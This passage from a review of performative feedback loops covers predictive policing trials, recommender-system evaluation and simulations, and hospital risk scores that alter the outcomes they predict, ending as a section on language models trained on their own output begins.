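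Patrols may also affect whether people report crime, which would restore the feedback loop through the public's calls. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites evidence that residents are more willing to report crime when they see the police as just and legitimate. Isaac cites a study of 26 American cities in which a 10% larger police force was associated with a 1.5% higher reporting rate for household thefts. He also cites a study which found that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after officers beat a man named Frank Jude. More policing could therefore raise or lower reporting, depending on how the police behave.

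### Feedback while crime changes

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) uses Baltimore's crime records to compare PredPol's algorithm with two ordinary hot-spot maps, one based on the past month and the other on a year or more. The simulation combines public reports, police discoveries and real changes in crime over 300 days, starting in January 2019. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any crime there, and in half of the eight settings the public also reported 40% of crimes.

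PredPol's algorithm detected the largest share of crime on average in seven of the eight settings, and it usually treated Black and white neighbourhoods more equally than the hot-spot maps did. But its patrols became more concentrated in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the long-term map. By the last day, the long-term map was the most accurate in six settings. PredPol would have looked better in an evaluation lasting a few weeks, which would not have shown how quickly its results were getting worse.

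The direction of the bias depended on the data. With records of aggravated assault, PredPol's patrols tended to shift towards Black neighbourhoods over time, but with records of all crimes they mostly shifted towards white ones. When the pattern of reported crime changed, patrols began to move to the new hot spots and became more equal for a while before concentrating again, whereas in the urn the loop strengthens steadily. This temporary shift fits the formula, in which reports can move patrols away from an area that no longer warrants them.

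Semsar and colleagues treat the police records as a complete list of crimes and use the same reporting rate everywhere, so the simulation can't show the kind of error found in Bogotá. Their simulated patrols also don't prevent crime. If they did, they would reduce the recorded crime that had attracted them.

### What field trials measured

The Los Angeles trial ran in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, targeting burglary, car theft and theft from cars. The map came from either PredPol's algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random, and officers did not know which. With an average amount of patrolling, crime fell by 7.4% on the algorithm's days and 3.5% on the analysts' days, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

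Brantingham and colleagues, two of whom had co-founded PredPol, later compared arrests on the algorithm's days with arrests on the analysts' days. They found no significant difference in the proportions of arrests by racial or ethnic group. Police made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts' boxes, but more crime had also occurred there. The ratio of arrests to crimes was similar in two divisions and lower on the algorithm's days in the third (8.5% against 14.9%).

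Isaac re-analysed these figures by dividing each group's arrests by its population, and found a significant increase in arrests of Black people in the algorithm's boxes. This finding is not convincing, because a division's population is the same on both kinds of day, so dividing by it cannot change the ratio of arrests between them. The significant increase seems to arise because the test treats rates per 100,000 people as if they were numbers of arrests. Isaac also found that arrest rates for Black residents rose by between 38% and 56% in the highest-crime parts of the three divisions after PredPol arrived, but had no comparison divisions to rule out other causes.

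Neither analysis tests for a runaway loop. The maps alternated at random from day to day, so the algorithm and the analysts both worked from records shaped by both kinds of patrol. Any distortion would have built up in both sets of maps, and comparing the two kinds of day would have missed it. The trial measured the immediate effects of a map, while a loop takes many rounds to develop. Also, the algorithm used reported crimes, so the extra arrests did not directly feed its next forecast.

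Two other trials provide evidence on how strong particular links in the loop are. Akpinar and colleagues report that a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant reduction in crime. In Pittsburgh, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones, and officers made only four arrests during 20,000 hot-spot patrols. So few arrests could hardly have driven a feedback loop, even if the software had been trained on them. But a fall in crime also changes the crime records, and forecasts trained on those records may send patrols elsewhere.

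*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) comes closest to measuring the feedback loop in a live system. Jabri studied an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people, where PredPol chose 24 boxes on the map of each district for officers to patrol per shift. In November 2019 the police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used in the forecasts, which changed the boxes officers saw. PredPol kept calculating the boxes for the original set of crimes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes officers were told to patrol with similar ones they never saw.

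Putting boxes on the map reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes, or nearly 30%, and Jabri found no sign that crime had moved to neighboring boxes. But calls about gunfire rose by more than 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, an increase larger than the average number of such calls. PredPol used both kinds of record in later forecasts, so the fall in serious crime would tend to send patrols away from a box, and the extra gunfire calls would tend to bring them back. Jabri also found that arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, with no comparable fall for Black people.

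This is field evidence of performative drift, but it covers only one cycle of the feedback loop. Jabri did not measure how much the changed records altered later maps, or whether the changes grew over time. The extra gunfire calls may have come from officers who heard shots, or from residents who were more willing to call when police were nearby. The department did not record where its cars went, so Jabri could estimate the effect of putting a box on the map but not the effect of the patrols.

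Independent reviews of crime predictions are rare because vendors have not released their raw data, according to The Markup (2021), a news organisation that examined PredPol's actual predictions. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries* reports that The Markup's investigation found predictions were often far more frequent in neighbourhoods that were not mainly white. The predictions alone cannot show whether the cause was more crime, more reporting or earlier patrols. Later crime records would not settle the matter, because patrols affect them too. Patrols can prevent crime, which makes a correct forecast look wrong, or uncover crime that nobody would have reported, which makes the forecast look more accurate than it was.

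No field study appears to have measured a complete runaway loop. Measuring one would require a department to randomly assign which areas follow the forecasts and keep that assignment for months so that any feedback could build up. The department would also need to log every patrol, including those that found nothing, and record whether an officer or a member of the public first reported each incident. Researchers could then rerun the forecasts without the incidents that patrols discovered and see how much the maps changed. They would also need repeated victim surveys in small areas to distinguish changes in crime from changes in reporting. Sending a few patrols to randomly chosen places, as tax agencies do when they audit some returns at random, would provide data on areas that the forecasts leave out.

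## Simulations and logged data from recommender systems

Recommender systems choose which films, songs or products to show each person, usually by predicting what that person is most likely to watch or buy. The resulting clicks become training data for the next version. A few data sets record how people respond to items chosen at random, so researchers can check this loop in a way they cannot yet check the one in policing. They have also run many simulations. People often draw three conclusions from this work together, although each could be true without the others: the loop narrows what people choose, it leaves them worse off, and it stops the operator from finding out. The evidence for the last is the strongest.

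### Clicks depend on what the system shows

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes exposure bias, in which a missing click may mean either that the person wasn't interested in an item or only that the system never showed it to them. Items near the top of a list also get more attention, however good they are.

Suppose a service with 1,000 members has two films. Its current model shows film A to 900 members and film B to the other 100. If 30% of those who see A click on it and 60% of those who see B do, the service records 270 clicks on A and 60 on B.

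To choose its next model, the service would normally hold back some recorded clicks and see which candidate predicts them best. A model that recommends A to everyone matches 82% of the clicks, and a model that recommends B matches 18%. The first model wins because it resembles the model that produced the clicks. If the service had instead shown each film to 500 members chosen at random, it would have recorded 150 clicks on A and 300 on B, and the second model would have won with 67%.

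Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, use the term "algorithmic confounding" for this mixing of people's tastes with the system's influence. Their example is MovieLens, a research website whose film ratings are a standard test for new recommenders. The site recommends films by collaborative filtering, which predicts what people will like from the behaviour of similar users, so Chaney et al. expect other collaborative filters to do well on its data.

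The service in the example could avoid the mistake by dividing clicks by showings, which gives 30% for A and 60% for B. To do this, it needs a record of everything it showed, just as a police department needs a record of patrols that found nothing. It would still have no click rate for a film it never showed, as the lender has no repayment data for applicants it refused.

### Testing models on random items

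Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, measured how often ordinary tests rank models wrongly. They used two data sets with both ordinary ratings and ratings of randomly chosen items. One has 300,000 ratings of 1,000 songs by 15,400 Yahoo! users, 5,400 of whom each also rated ten random songs. The other comes from a mock online shop, where 290 people each rated 24 coats they had picked themselves and 16 picked at random.

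The researchers trained 104 models on ordinary ratings. They ranked the models twice, once on ordinary ratings they had held back and once on the random items. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of models, 0 if they agree on half the pairs and −1 if they agree on none. τ was 0.62 for songs and 0.20 for coats. Ignoring ties, this means the ordinary test put 19% of pairs in the wrong order for songs and 40% for coats. When only the top five places in each recommended list counted, τ for coats was −0.04, about what ranking the models at random would give.

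The table converts their full-list results into the share of pairs that each test ordered the same way as the random items did.

| Ratings used to rank the models | Songs | Coats |
|---|---|---|
| All held-back ratings | 81% | 60% |
| All, weighted by the estimated chance of exposure | 82% | 61% |
| Popular and other items scored separately, then averaged | 86% | 64% |
| Without the five most popular items | 86% | 75% |
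| Only the five most popular items | 67% | 40% |

The second row uses the same kind of weighting that a lender could use after a lottery, but here nobody had recorded the chances of exposure, so Jadidinejad and colleagues estimated them from each item's popularity. The weighting barely helped. Leaving out the five favourites worked better for full lists, but for songs it made the ranking worse when only the top five places counted.

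A few popular items can decide which of two models scores higher on a test. Matrix factorisation describes each user and each song with a short list of numbers and combines the two lists to predict a rating. Another model, BPR, learns which of two songs a user would prefer. BPR did much better on the five most popular songs, which had 8% of the test ratings, and somewhat worse on the other 995. On the ordinary test, BPR scored 0.270 and matrix factorisation 0.266, where 1 is a perfect ranking. On random songs, BPR scored 0.169 and matrix factorisation 0.172. The researchers call this Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found within each group reverses when the groups are combined, but it differs from the textbook version because matrix factorisation did better in only one of the two groups.

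These differences are statistically significant but tiny. Many of the 104 models are versions of the same algorithm in different sizes, so some of the misplaced pairs probably performed almost equally well. In the coat data, people chose the ordinary items themselves, so the errors come from shoppers' habits as well as from any recommender. Random items are also an imperfect standard because they test a model on the whole catalogue, while accuracy in a real service matters mostly for the few items it would show.

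Later work confirms that the choice of standard matters. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) compared rankings from sparse records with rankings from much more complete user feedback. Their agreement depended on the data set and on which complete feedback served as the standard, and no test design was best everywhere. *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025) warns that uncorrected tests can also disagree with A/B tests, in which a service tries two versions on randomly chosen users.

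An operator can collect its own random data. *ACT* (2025) describes a recommender that shows two randomly chosen items in prominent positions for a small fraction of requests. It draws them from a pool of candidates it has already selected, so the operator still learns nothing about items outside that pool.

This is good evidence, from real people's ratings, that an operator can choose the wrong model without knowing it, but it doesn't directly show missed drift because each data set measures people's tastes only once. To test whether a change can go unseen in ordinary records, researchers would need random samples from the same service at different times.

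### Whether choices become narrower

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. Ten new items arrived in each round, and every user chose one item they had not chosen before. Users could judge an item's value almost perfectly, but they multiplied it by n^(−0.8), where n was the item's place in the recommended list. The tenth item therefore had to seem 6.3 times as good as the first to be equally attractive.

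The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with a random recommender and an ideal one based on everyone's actual tastes. The random recommender forms an open loop because past choices don't affect what it shows. To measure overlap, they paired each user with the most similar user according to the recommender, then divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. People with similar tastes should choose some of the same items, so the researchers subtracted the overlap the same pair would have had under the ideal recommender.

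When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly more similar than under the ideal recommender, then returned to its level. With retraining in every round, all four recommenders made users more similar than the ideal one did, and the effect grew. The random recommender did not have this effect. Among randomly paired users, recommending the most popular items increased similarity the most, and matching items to users by their attributes increased it the least.

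The result depends partly on how users are paired. A recommender gives similar lists to users it considers similar, so pairing those users is likely to show a lot of overlap. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) repeated the study but paired users by their true tastes, and no longer found that every recommender made users more alike than the ideal one did. The paper treats both ways of pairing as reasonable.

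A recommender can also fall short of the ideal because its model is too simple to represent unusual tastes, in which case it will recommend similar items to everyone, however good its data. To isolate the effect of the feedback loop, *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) compares two copies of the same model. One learns from responses to its own recommendations, and the other from responses to random items. Both then recommend the items they predict people will like.

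The loop made recommendations more alike across users in a simulation built from MovieLens ratings, but less alike in a version of Chaney and colleagues' simulation. The second result is consistent with the original finding that recommenders made users more similar than an ideal recommender would, but it suggests that the loop was not always the cause. Krauth and colleagues conclude that the type of model and the amount of data can matter more than the loop.

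**When tastes change too.** In both of those studies, people's tastes stay fixed and only their choices change. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, examine what happens if recommendations also change tastes, which would be performative drift. In their simulation, a user's interest in an item is a number μ, and the chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). A click raises μ by δ, and ignoring the item lowers it by δ. The average change each time the system shows the item is therefore

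δ · (2/(1 + e^(−μ)) − 1)

If a user's interest μ in an item is 0.5, the user clicks 62% of the time, and interest rises by about 0.24δ on average. Higher interest leads to more clicks, which raise interest further. Interest that starts at −0.5 tends to fall. Jiang and colleagues prove that under conditions like these, interest in an item that the system keeps showing eventually rises or falls without limit. They also simulated recommenders that showed five items at a time from a set of 100, and all except the random one soon concentrated on five items.

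This depends on δ being positive. If people tire of things they click on, δ is negative, and the same formula moves their interest back towards zero. Jiang and colleagues drew δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so about half their simulated items should have behaved this way, although they state that interest in every item would run to an extreme. The simulation shows what happens if interest reinforces itself, but not how often it does so in real people.

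Exploration does not necessarily protect users, since even random recommendations slowly push self-reinforcing interests to extremes. A little randomness can speed this up by helping the system discover the items whose appeal grows fastest. A steady supply of new items protects users better because the system then does not have to show any one item too often. Perfect information does not prevent narrowing. One simulated recommender always knew the user's exact interests, and it narrowed them faster than the recommenders that had to learn them.

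Later simulations start from real purchases. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), by Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, used the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers across 1,561 product categories to simulate two years of shopping, with the recommender retrained monthly. For each purchase, a customer followed one of 20 recommendations with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise, the customer chose from a set of 40% popular items, 40% items they had bought before and 20% items new to them.

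The researchers measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly and approaches 1 when they are concentrated on a few items. As the adoption rate rose from 0 to 100%, the average customer's coefficient fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender. But under most recommenders, all customers' combined purchases became more concentrated, by as much as 28%.

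A recommender can make each customer's purchases more varied while making customers more alike. LightGCN, the recommender with the largest collective effect, recommended only the 20 most popular categories. Customers spread their purchases more evenly, but over the same few categories, so the overlap between customers rose by 110%. Under another recommender, NeuMF, the overlap fell by up to 33%.

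The individual measure can also mislead because it covers only the products a person has bought. Someone who buys coffee five times and tea five times has a coefficient of 0. Someone who buys coffee six times and four other products once each has a coefficient of 0.4, and so counts as less diverse despite buying five products instead of two.

In February 2026, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues published a follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, which added listening records from the music service Last.fm, replaced some of the recommenders and tracked diversity month by month. At the end of the simulation, higher adoption was again associated with more even individual habits, strongly on Last.fm but only mildly on Amazon. Collective concentration rose sharply on Amazon under some recommenders, in one case from 0.71 to 0.95, but changed little on Last.fm.

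The main new result was that individual diversity fell over time whenever the adoption rate stayed fixed. The researchers therefore call the apparent rise in individual diversity illusory, which seems too strong, because diversity fell even when the adoption rate was zero and nobody followed recommendations. Something other than the recommendations must explain at least part of the fall, perhaps the rule that people often choose from their own past favourites. Comparing adoption rates at the same date better isolates the effect of recommendations, and in that comparison individual diversity usually rose with adoption.

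Field studies have also found mixed results. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Lee and Hosanagar at an online retailer, in which collaborative filtering made individual purchases more diverse but collective purchases less diverse. They also cite research on Spotify that found recommendations reduced the variety of what people listened to. Recommenders clearly can change how varied people's choices are, but they do not always narrow each person's choices.

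### Whether users lose

Narrower choices aren't necessarily worse for users. If a recommender helps two people find the same excellent film, their choices become more alike and both people benefit. Few of these studies measure what the choices are worth to users, which is necessary to show that users lose.

Chaney and colleagues could measure this because they had set the value of every item for every user. Users who got less value, relative to the ideal recommender, generally became more like their nearest neighbours. The loop may have pushed them towards poor choices, but unusual tastes are also hard to model, which could by itself cause both poor recommendations and too much similarity. According to the paper's title, confounding decreases utility, but the abstract contains only the weaker claim that behaviour becomes more alike without any gain in utility.

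Krauth and colleagues provide better evidence that the loop itself does harm. They tested their models on 100,000 random pairs of users and items. In both simulations, the model that learned from its own recommendations generally predicted ratings less accurately than the copy that learned from random items. This held even in the simulation where the loop made recommendations less alike, so a loop can reduce accuracy without making users more similar. However, a real service would have to show people random items to collect that data, and the comparison leaves out the downside for them.

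Krauth and colleagues also tested a correction that gives more weight to ratings of items the system had been unlikely to recommend. In a separate simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, it reduced the average squared error from 2.00 to 1.82. The method can handle a system that never recommends the same item twice to the same person, provided that each item had some chance of reaching each person at some point. It uses old ratings in place of new ones, which assumes that people's responses stay the same over time. For tastes that drift, the researchers suggest a model that changes over time, but they do not test one.

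The other simulations give little evidence about whether users are better or worse off. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, the recommender that pushed interests to extremes fastest also got the most clicks in the long run. An operator that judged it by clicks would consider it a success, but the simulation doesn't show whether users would agree. Barlacchi and colleagues measure only what people buy or play, and their simulated customers ignore price and brand loyalty.

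A loss would be equally hard to notice from the number of choices in Chaney and colleagues' simulation, where every user takes exactly one item per round, however bad the options are. Real users can cancel a subscription or stop opening an app, so a service could give one randomly chosen group a different recommender for several months and compare how many people leave. This would measure at least one kind of loss without assuming anything about how people choose.

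## Hospital risk scores that change the outcomes they predict

Hospitals use risk scores to decide which patients need closer monitoring, early treatment or a follow-up appointment. A hospital usually finds out what happened to each patient, whereas a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. But the hospital can't see what would have happened if staff had treated the patient differently. Once a score guides treatment, the recorded outcomes depend on both how ill the patients were and what staff did in response.

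Much of the research on this problem consists of arguments, proofs and simulations. Two of the simulations start from real patient records, but the researchers altered the outcomes to imitate the effects of a score instead of observing those effects in a working hospital.

### When treatment makes a good score look wrong

Suppose a score gives 1,000 patients a 40% risk of septic shock, a dangerous drop in blood pressure caused by infection. The hospital sends an alert for any risk above 30%, so staff treat all 1,000 early, which halves their risk. As a result, 200 go into shock instead of 400, and the predicted risk now looks twice as high as it should be. As in the earlier example of a hospital with a treatment cutoff, retraining on these records lowers the predicted risk, here to 20%. The alerts then stop, staff no longer treat these patients early, and the rate of shock rises back to 40%.

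The hospital would have the same records if intrinsic drift had made its patients healthier and the treatment had done nothing. In that case, stopping the alerts would spare patients a useless treatment.

In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) point out that the better a model and its treatments work, the faster the model will appear to deteriorate. If early treatment prevented three quarters of cases instead of half, only 100 patients would go into shock and the score would look four times too high. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, warn that clinicians may lose trust in such a score and stop using it.

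Retraining is a common response to intrinsic drift. In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) mention a sepsis model that went out of use after the COVID-19 pandemic changed the data, a problem for which retraining was recommended. They then simulated what retraining does when a model also affects outcomes. Despite the paper's title, they did not study real-world usage.

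The researchers' main retraining experiment used intensive-care records from a Boston hospital and a model that predicted death. They split the records into ten periods, trained the model on one period, simulated its use in the next, and retrained it. They set the alarm threshold to catch 90% of deaths and changed some correctly predicted deaths to survivals to represent successful treatment.

The AUC measures accuracy as the probability that a model assigns a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to one who survives. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. When treatment prevented just 5% of correctly predicted deaths, one round of retraining cut the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity, the share of survivors for whom the model raises no alarm, fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so false alarms among 1,000 survivors would rise from 560 to 730.

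Performance roughly levelled off after one or two rounds. Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 0.60 when the model had no effect, 0.48 when treatment prevented 5% of correctly predicted deaths, and 0.41 when it prevented 50%. Surprisingly, the first 5% lowered specificity more than the next 45 percentage points. This may be partly because the researchers also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly expected to survive would die of neglect. If about one patient in ten died originally, neglect would have changed roughly as many outcomes as treatment did at the 5% setting. Deaths among patients who look healthy are also especially likely to cause false alarms, because the threshold has to be very low to catch them.

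The researchers tried recording which patients had received care because of a prediction, and tried leaving those patients out of the training data. These corrections mostly restored the area under the precision–recall curve, one summary of accuracy, but not the lost specificity.

One score can also change the data used to train another. In a second experiment, Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that helped prevent kidney injury, then trained another model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 were linked to kidney injury. When half of the first model's correct alerts prevented harm, the data contained 185 fewer deaths. The second model's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might have missed most of the decline in performance.

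### When withholding care makes a harmful score look right

A score can also lead staff to give patients less care. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to reduce unnecessary radiotherapy for patients with terminal cancer. It decides to treat only those with a good chance of living another six months. People with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients who would have benefited.

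Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with slow-growing tumours, of whom 60% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 1,000 have fast-growing tumours, and 40% survive six months with radiotherapy but 20% without it. When the hospital treats everyone, the model's AUC for predicting survival is 0.60. When it stops treating the second group, 200 more people die within six months and the AUC rises to 0.71. The model separates survivors from non-survivors better because withholding treatment has widened the gap in survival between the two tumour groups.

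Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means when a score divides patients into two groups and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one.

| Patients treated under the new score | If the hospital used to treat everyone | If the hospital used to treat no one |
|---|---|---|
| Those at high risk of a bad outcome | A higher AUC means benefit, a lower one harm | A higher AUC means harm, a lower one benefit |
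| Those likely to have a good outcome | A higher AUC means harm, a lower one benefit | A higher AUC means benefit, a lower one harm |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the bottom left cell and the septic shock example in the top right, where successful treatment lowers the AUC by making high-risk patients more like everyone else. The researchers suggest that this could change how we interpret a 2021 evaluation of a widely used sepsis model, since poor accuracy after deployment can be a sign of successful treatment. They also calculated results for a range of treatment effects, without using patient data. Harmful scores raised the AUC even without extreme assumptions, in some cases by more than 0.1.

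A calibration check, which compares predicted risks with observed rates, would at first reveal the problem in the radiotherapy example. The model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 20% do. If the hospital retrains the model, the new prediction will be 20%, which is correct as long as the hospital continues to withhold treatment. The model is then performatively stable, and neither its AUC nor its calibration gives the hospital any reason to resume treatment.

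Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a score is well calibrated both before and after deployment, it has not changed any group's outcomes. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients on whom it had no effect. But the proof assumes that nothing else changes. Suppose the untreated risk of septic shock rises from 40% to 80%, perhaps because of a more dangerous infection, and early treatment still halves it. The score still predicts 40%, and 40% of the treated patients go into shock, so it appears perfectly calibrated even though the untreated risk has doubled.

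Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the feedback loop hides an improvement. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on data from 2015–20 predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital therefore refuses them ECMO, and they die. A model retrained on those deaths predicts 0% survival for such patients. ECMO technology may have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital has no data to show it.

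Doctors do use predictions to limit treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is meant to prevent overtreatment of patients with a poor predicted outcome. The score isn't necessarily harmful, since more treatment might not help these patients.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated the effects of repeated retraining using 31,269 intensive-care records. About 10% of the patients had died, and the model at first wrongly predicted death for 20% of survivors. Whenever the model made this error, the researchers changed the patient's outcome from survival to death, as if doctors had given only palliative care. They then retrained the model on the altered records.

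For every 1,000 patients, this means 180 of the 900 who would have survived now die, so deaths rise from 100 to 280. The hospital's records would contain no false alarms, because every patient the model predicted would die did. If the model had originally predicted 70 of the 100 deaths, it would now appear to have predicted 250 of 280, or 89%.

Adam and colleagues could see the damage because they tested the models on unaltered outcomes, which a real hospital would not have. In one experiment, the false-positive rate kept rising with each update while the AUC stayed about the same. The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, and retraining hardly changed the ranking even though it made the model predict death for more people.

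The researchers call this a worst-case analysis. An intensive-care unit would probably notice if its deaths nearly tripled, even without monitoring the model. A weaker effect would be harder to notice but would do less damage. When the simulated doctors sometimes ignored the model, its false-positive rate generally rose more slowly.

The best way to retrain depended on whether the data contained feedback. An earlier study had recommended retraining on only the past year's data, because that method adapted fastest after the hospital changed its record system in 2008. When Adam and colleagues added feedback, it became one of the worst, because the model no longer had older, unaltered records to learn from. Discarding the records of everyone the model predicted would die worked almost as well as removing only the false deaths. But the model then gets no new data on those patients, so it would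 never learn that a better treatment had made them more likely to survive.

### Six ways to monitor a readmission score

A hospital can monitor a risk score more easily if it asks a precise question about the score's predictions. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares six monitoring procedures for a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. The model estimates each patient's risk with and without an early follow-up appointment, but the hospital learns only the outcome of the option it chooses.

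Patients who did not get a follow-up appointment are not typical, so checking the model's no-follow-up predictions only on them can mislead, even though no appointment affected their outcomes. Suppose the model predicts that 1,000 patients would stay out of hospital without follow-up. Of these, 800 have a 5% risk of readmission and 200 have a 30% risk. If none got an appointment, 100 would return, so the model's negative predictive value (NPV), the percentage of these predictions that are right, would be 90%.

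Clinicians give appointments to 90% of the riskier patients and 10% of the others. That leaves 740 patients without follow-up, only 20 of them from the riskier group. About 42 of the 740 return, which gives an NPV of 94.3%. If the riskier group's risk then doubles to 60%, the true NPV falls from 90% to 84%. The hospital sees a fall only to 93.5% among the patients without follow-up, because clinicians have given appointments to most of the riskier group.

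To correct this, the hospital can weight each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they received, as a lender could after approving applicants by lottery. Each of the 20 riskier patients then counts as ten, and the estimate returns to 84%. But a few patients now have a large influence on the result, so the hospital may need a lot of data to distinguish drift from chance.

As with loans, the weighting requires overlap and no unrecorded reasons for treatment. Feng and colleagues note that overlap is more likely to fail when a model is accurate, because clinicians then have more reason to follow it. The second condition fails if, for example, a nurse arranges follow-up because a patient seems confused and nobody records the confusion. The hospital cannot verify this condition from its records, but assigning treatment at random with known probabilities guarantees both conditions.

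Each of the six procedures pairs one of three criteria with one of two sources of data, either ordinary clinical decisions or randomised treatment. The first criterion requires the NPV and the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of predicted readmissions that happen, to stay above set levels. The second requires the same within chosen subgroups. The third requires that the model not be overconfident, meaning that its predicted risks must not be further from 50% than the actual risks by more than a small tolerance. With a tolerance of two points, a model that predicts a 20% risk is overconfident if the actual risk is above 22%.

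| Criterion | Requirements with ordinary decisions | Requirements with randomised treatment | Speed in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average PPV and NPV | Overlap, no unrecorded reasons for treatment, and a preliminary study of how clinicians choose treatments | Some chance of each treatment | Slower than the overconfidence test |
| PPV and NPV in subgroups | The same, plus a target for each subgroup | Some chance of each treatment, plus subgroup targets | Faster or slower than the average, depending on who is affected |
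| Overconfident predictions | No unrecorded reasons for treatment | Randomisation only | Fastest of the corrected procedures |

The overconfidence test does not need overlap because it compares each prediction with the outcome of the treatment the patient received. This prevents false alarms, but the test can't detect a change in the outcomes of a treatment that nobody gets. It is also harder to interpret than the others because an alarm may mean that the model was slightly wrong about a small group from the beginning.

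Feng and colleagues tested the procedures on simulated patients. After the first 500, risk suddenly changed by 10 or 20 percentage points, either for everyone or for a subgroup. The tests also included a naive monitor that did not correct for treatment decisions. This monitor detected the change fastest when it affected everyone, partly because its PPV had already dropped when the hospital started using the model. In other cases it could be among the slowest. The overconfidence test was consistently the best of the corrected procedures, especially when the change was small or affected few patients.

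Randomisation sped up detection when the risk changed for patients with follow-up, because more patients got appointments than under ordinary decisions. It slowed detection when the risk changed for patients without follow-up, because it left fewer such patients. It made little difference to the overconfidence test, and Feng and colleagues conclude that using this test with ordinary clinical data would be reasonable in their example.

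The simulation favours that choice in two ways. Its clinicians never had unrecorded reasons for their decisions, so the assumption, which a hospital can't verify, was always true. The simulated drift also always moved actual risks towards 50%, which is the change the overconfidence test detects. With a cutoff of 50%, none of the three criteria would raise an alarm if a group's actual risk fell from 40% to 20%. That may be acceptable for safety monitoring, but the hospital could keep giving appointments to people who no longer need them.

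### Measuring the effect of the score itself

A model can predict accurately and still make patients worse off, so hospitals also need to check whether using it improves outcomes. Comparing death rates before and after its introduction is not enough, because other treatments or the patients may have changed at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which randomly chosen caregivers get the score and others do not. With large enough groups, a difference in patient outcomes shows whether the score helps or harms. Balcarcel and colleagues also value such trials, but note that they can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

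Another option is to predict each patient's risk under each treatment. In the septic shock example, such a model would give a risk of 40% without early treatment and 20% with it. Successful treatment would then not have to make patients look low-risk when the model is retrained. But if staff treat everyone who gets an alert, the hospital has no recent data to check the 40% against. If the untreated risk rose to 80% and treatment still halved it, the hospital would see the risk among treated patients rise from 20% to 40%, but couldn't tell whether the illness had become more dangerous or the treatment less effective.

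Better records would help with either approach. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to track everyone whose care a prediction has affected. Xie, Zhang and Cheung (2026), in *When Prediction Shapes the Future*, propose storing each outcome with the model version, the prediction, the rule for acting on it, the action taken and any human override. They acknowledge that such a record alone cannot show what effect the action had. A hospital could keep measuring that effect as patients and treatments change by maintaining a holdout set, a group of patients whose care the score does not guide. It would have to decide how large the group should be and whether withholding the score is ethical.

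## Language models trained on their own output and on user feedback

A hospital risk score changes some of the outcomes it later learns from, but a language model can write the training data itself. This happens by accident when developers collect text from the web, because a significant share of that text now comes from AI, according to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026). Developers also deliberately train models on their own answers, or train a small model on the output of a larger one. User ratings can also shape training, because developers can train the next version to give the kind of answers that people rate highly.

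Researchers have measured the first two loops mostly in small models. The best-documented case of the third comes from OpenAI's accounts of an update it withdrew.

### How rare cases disappear

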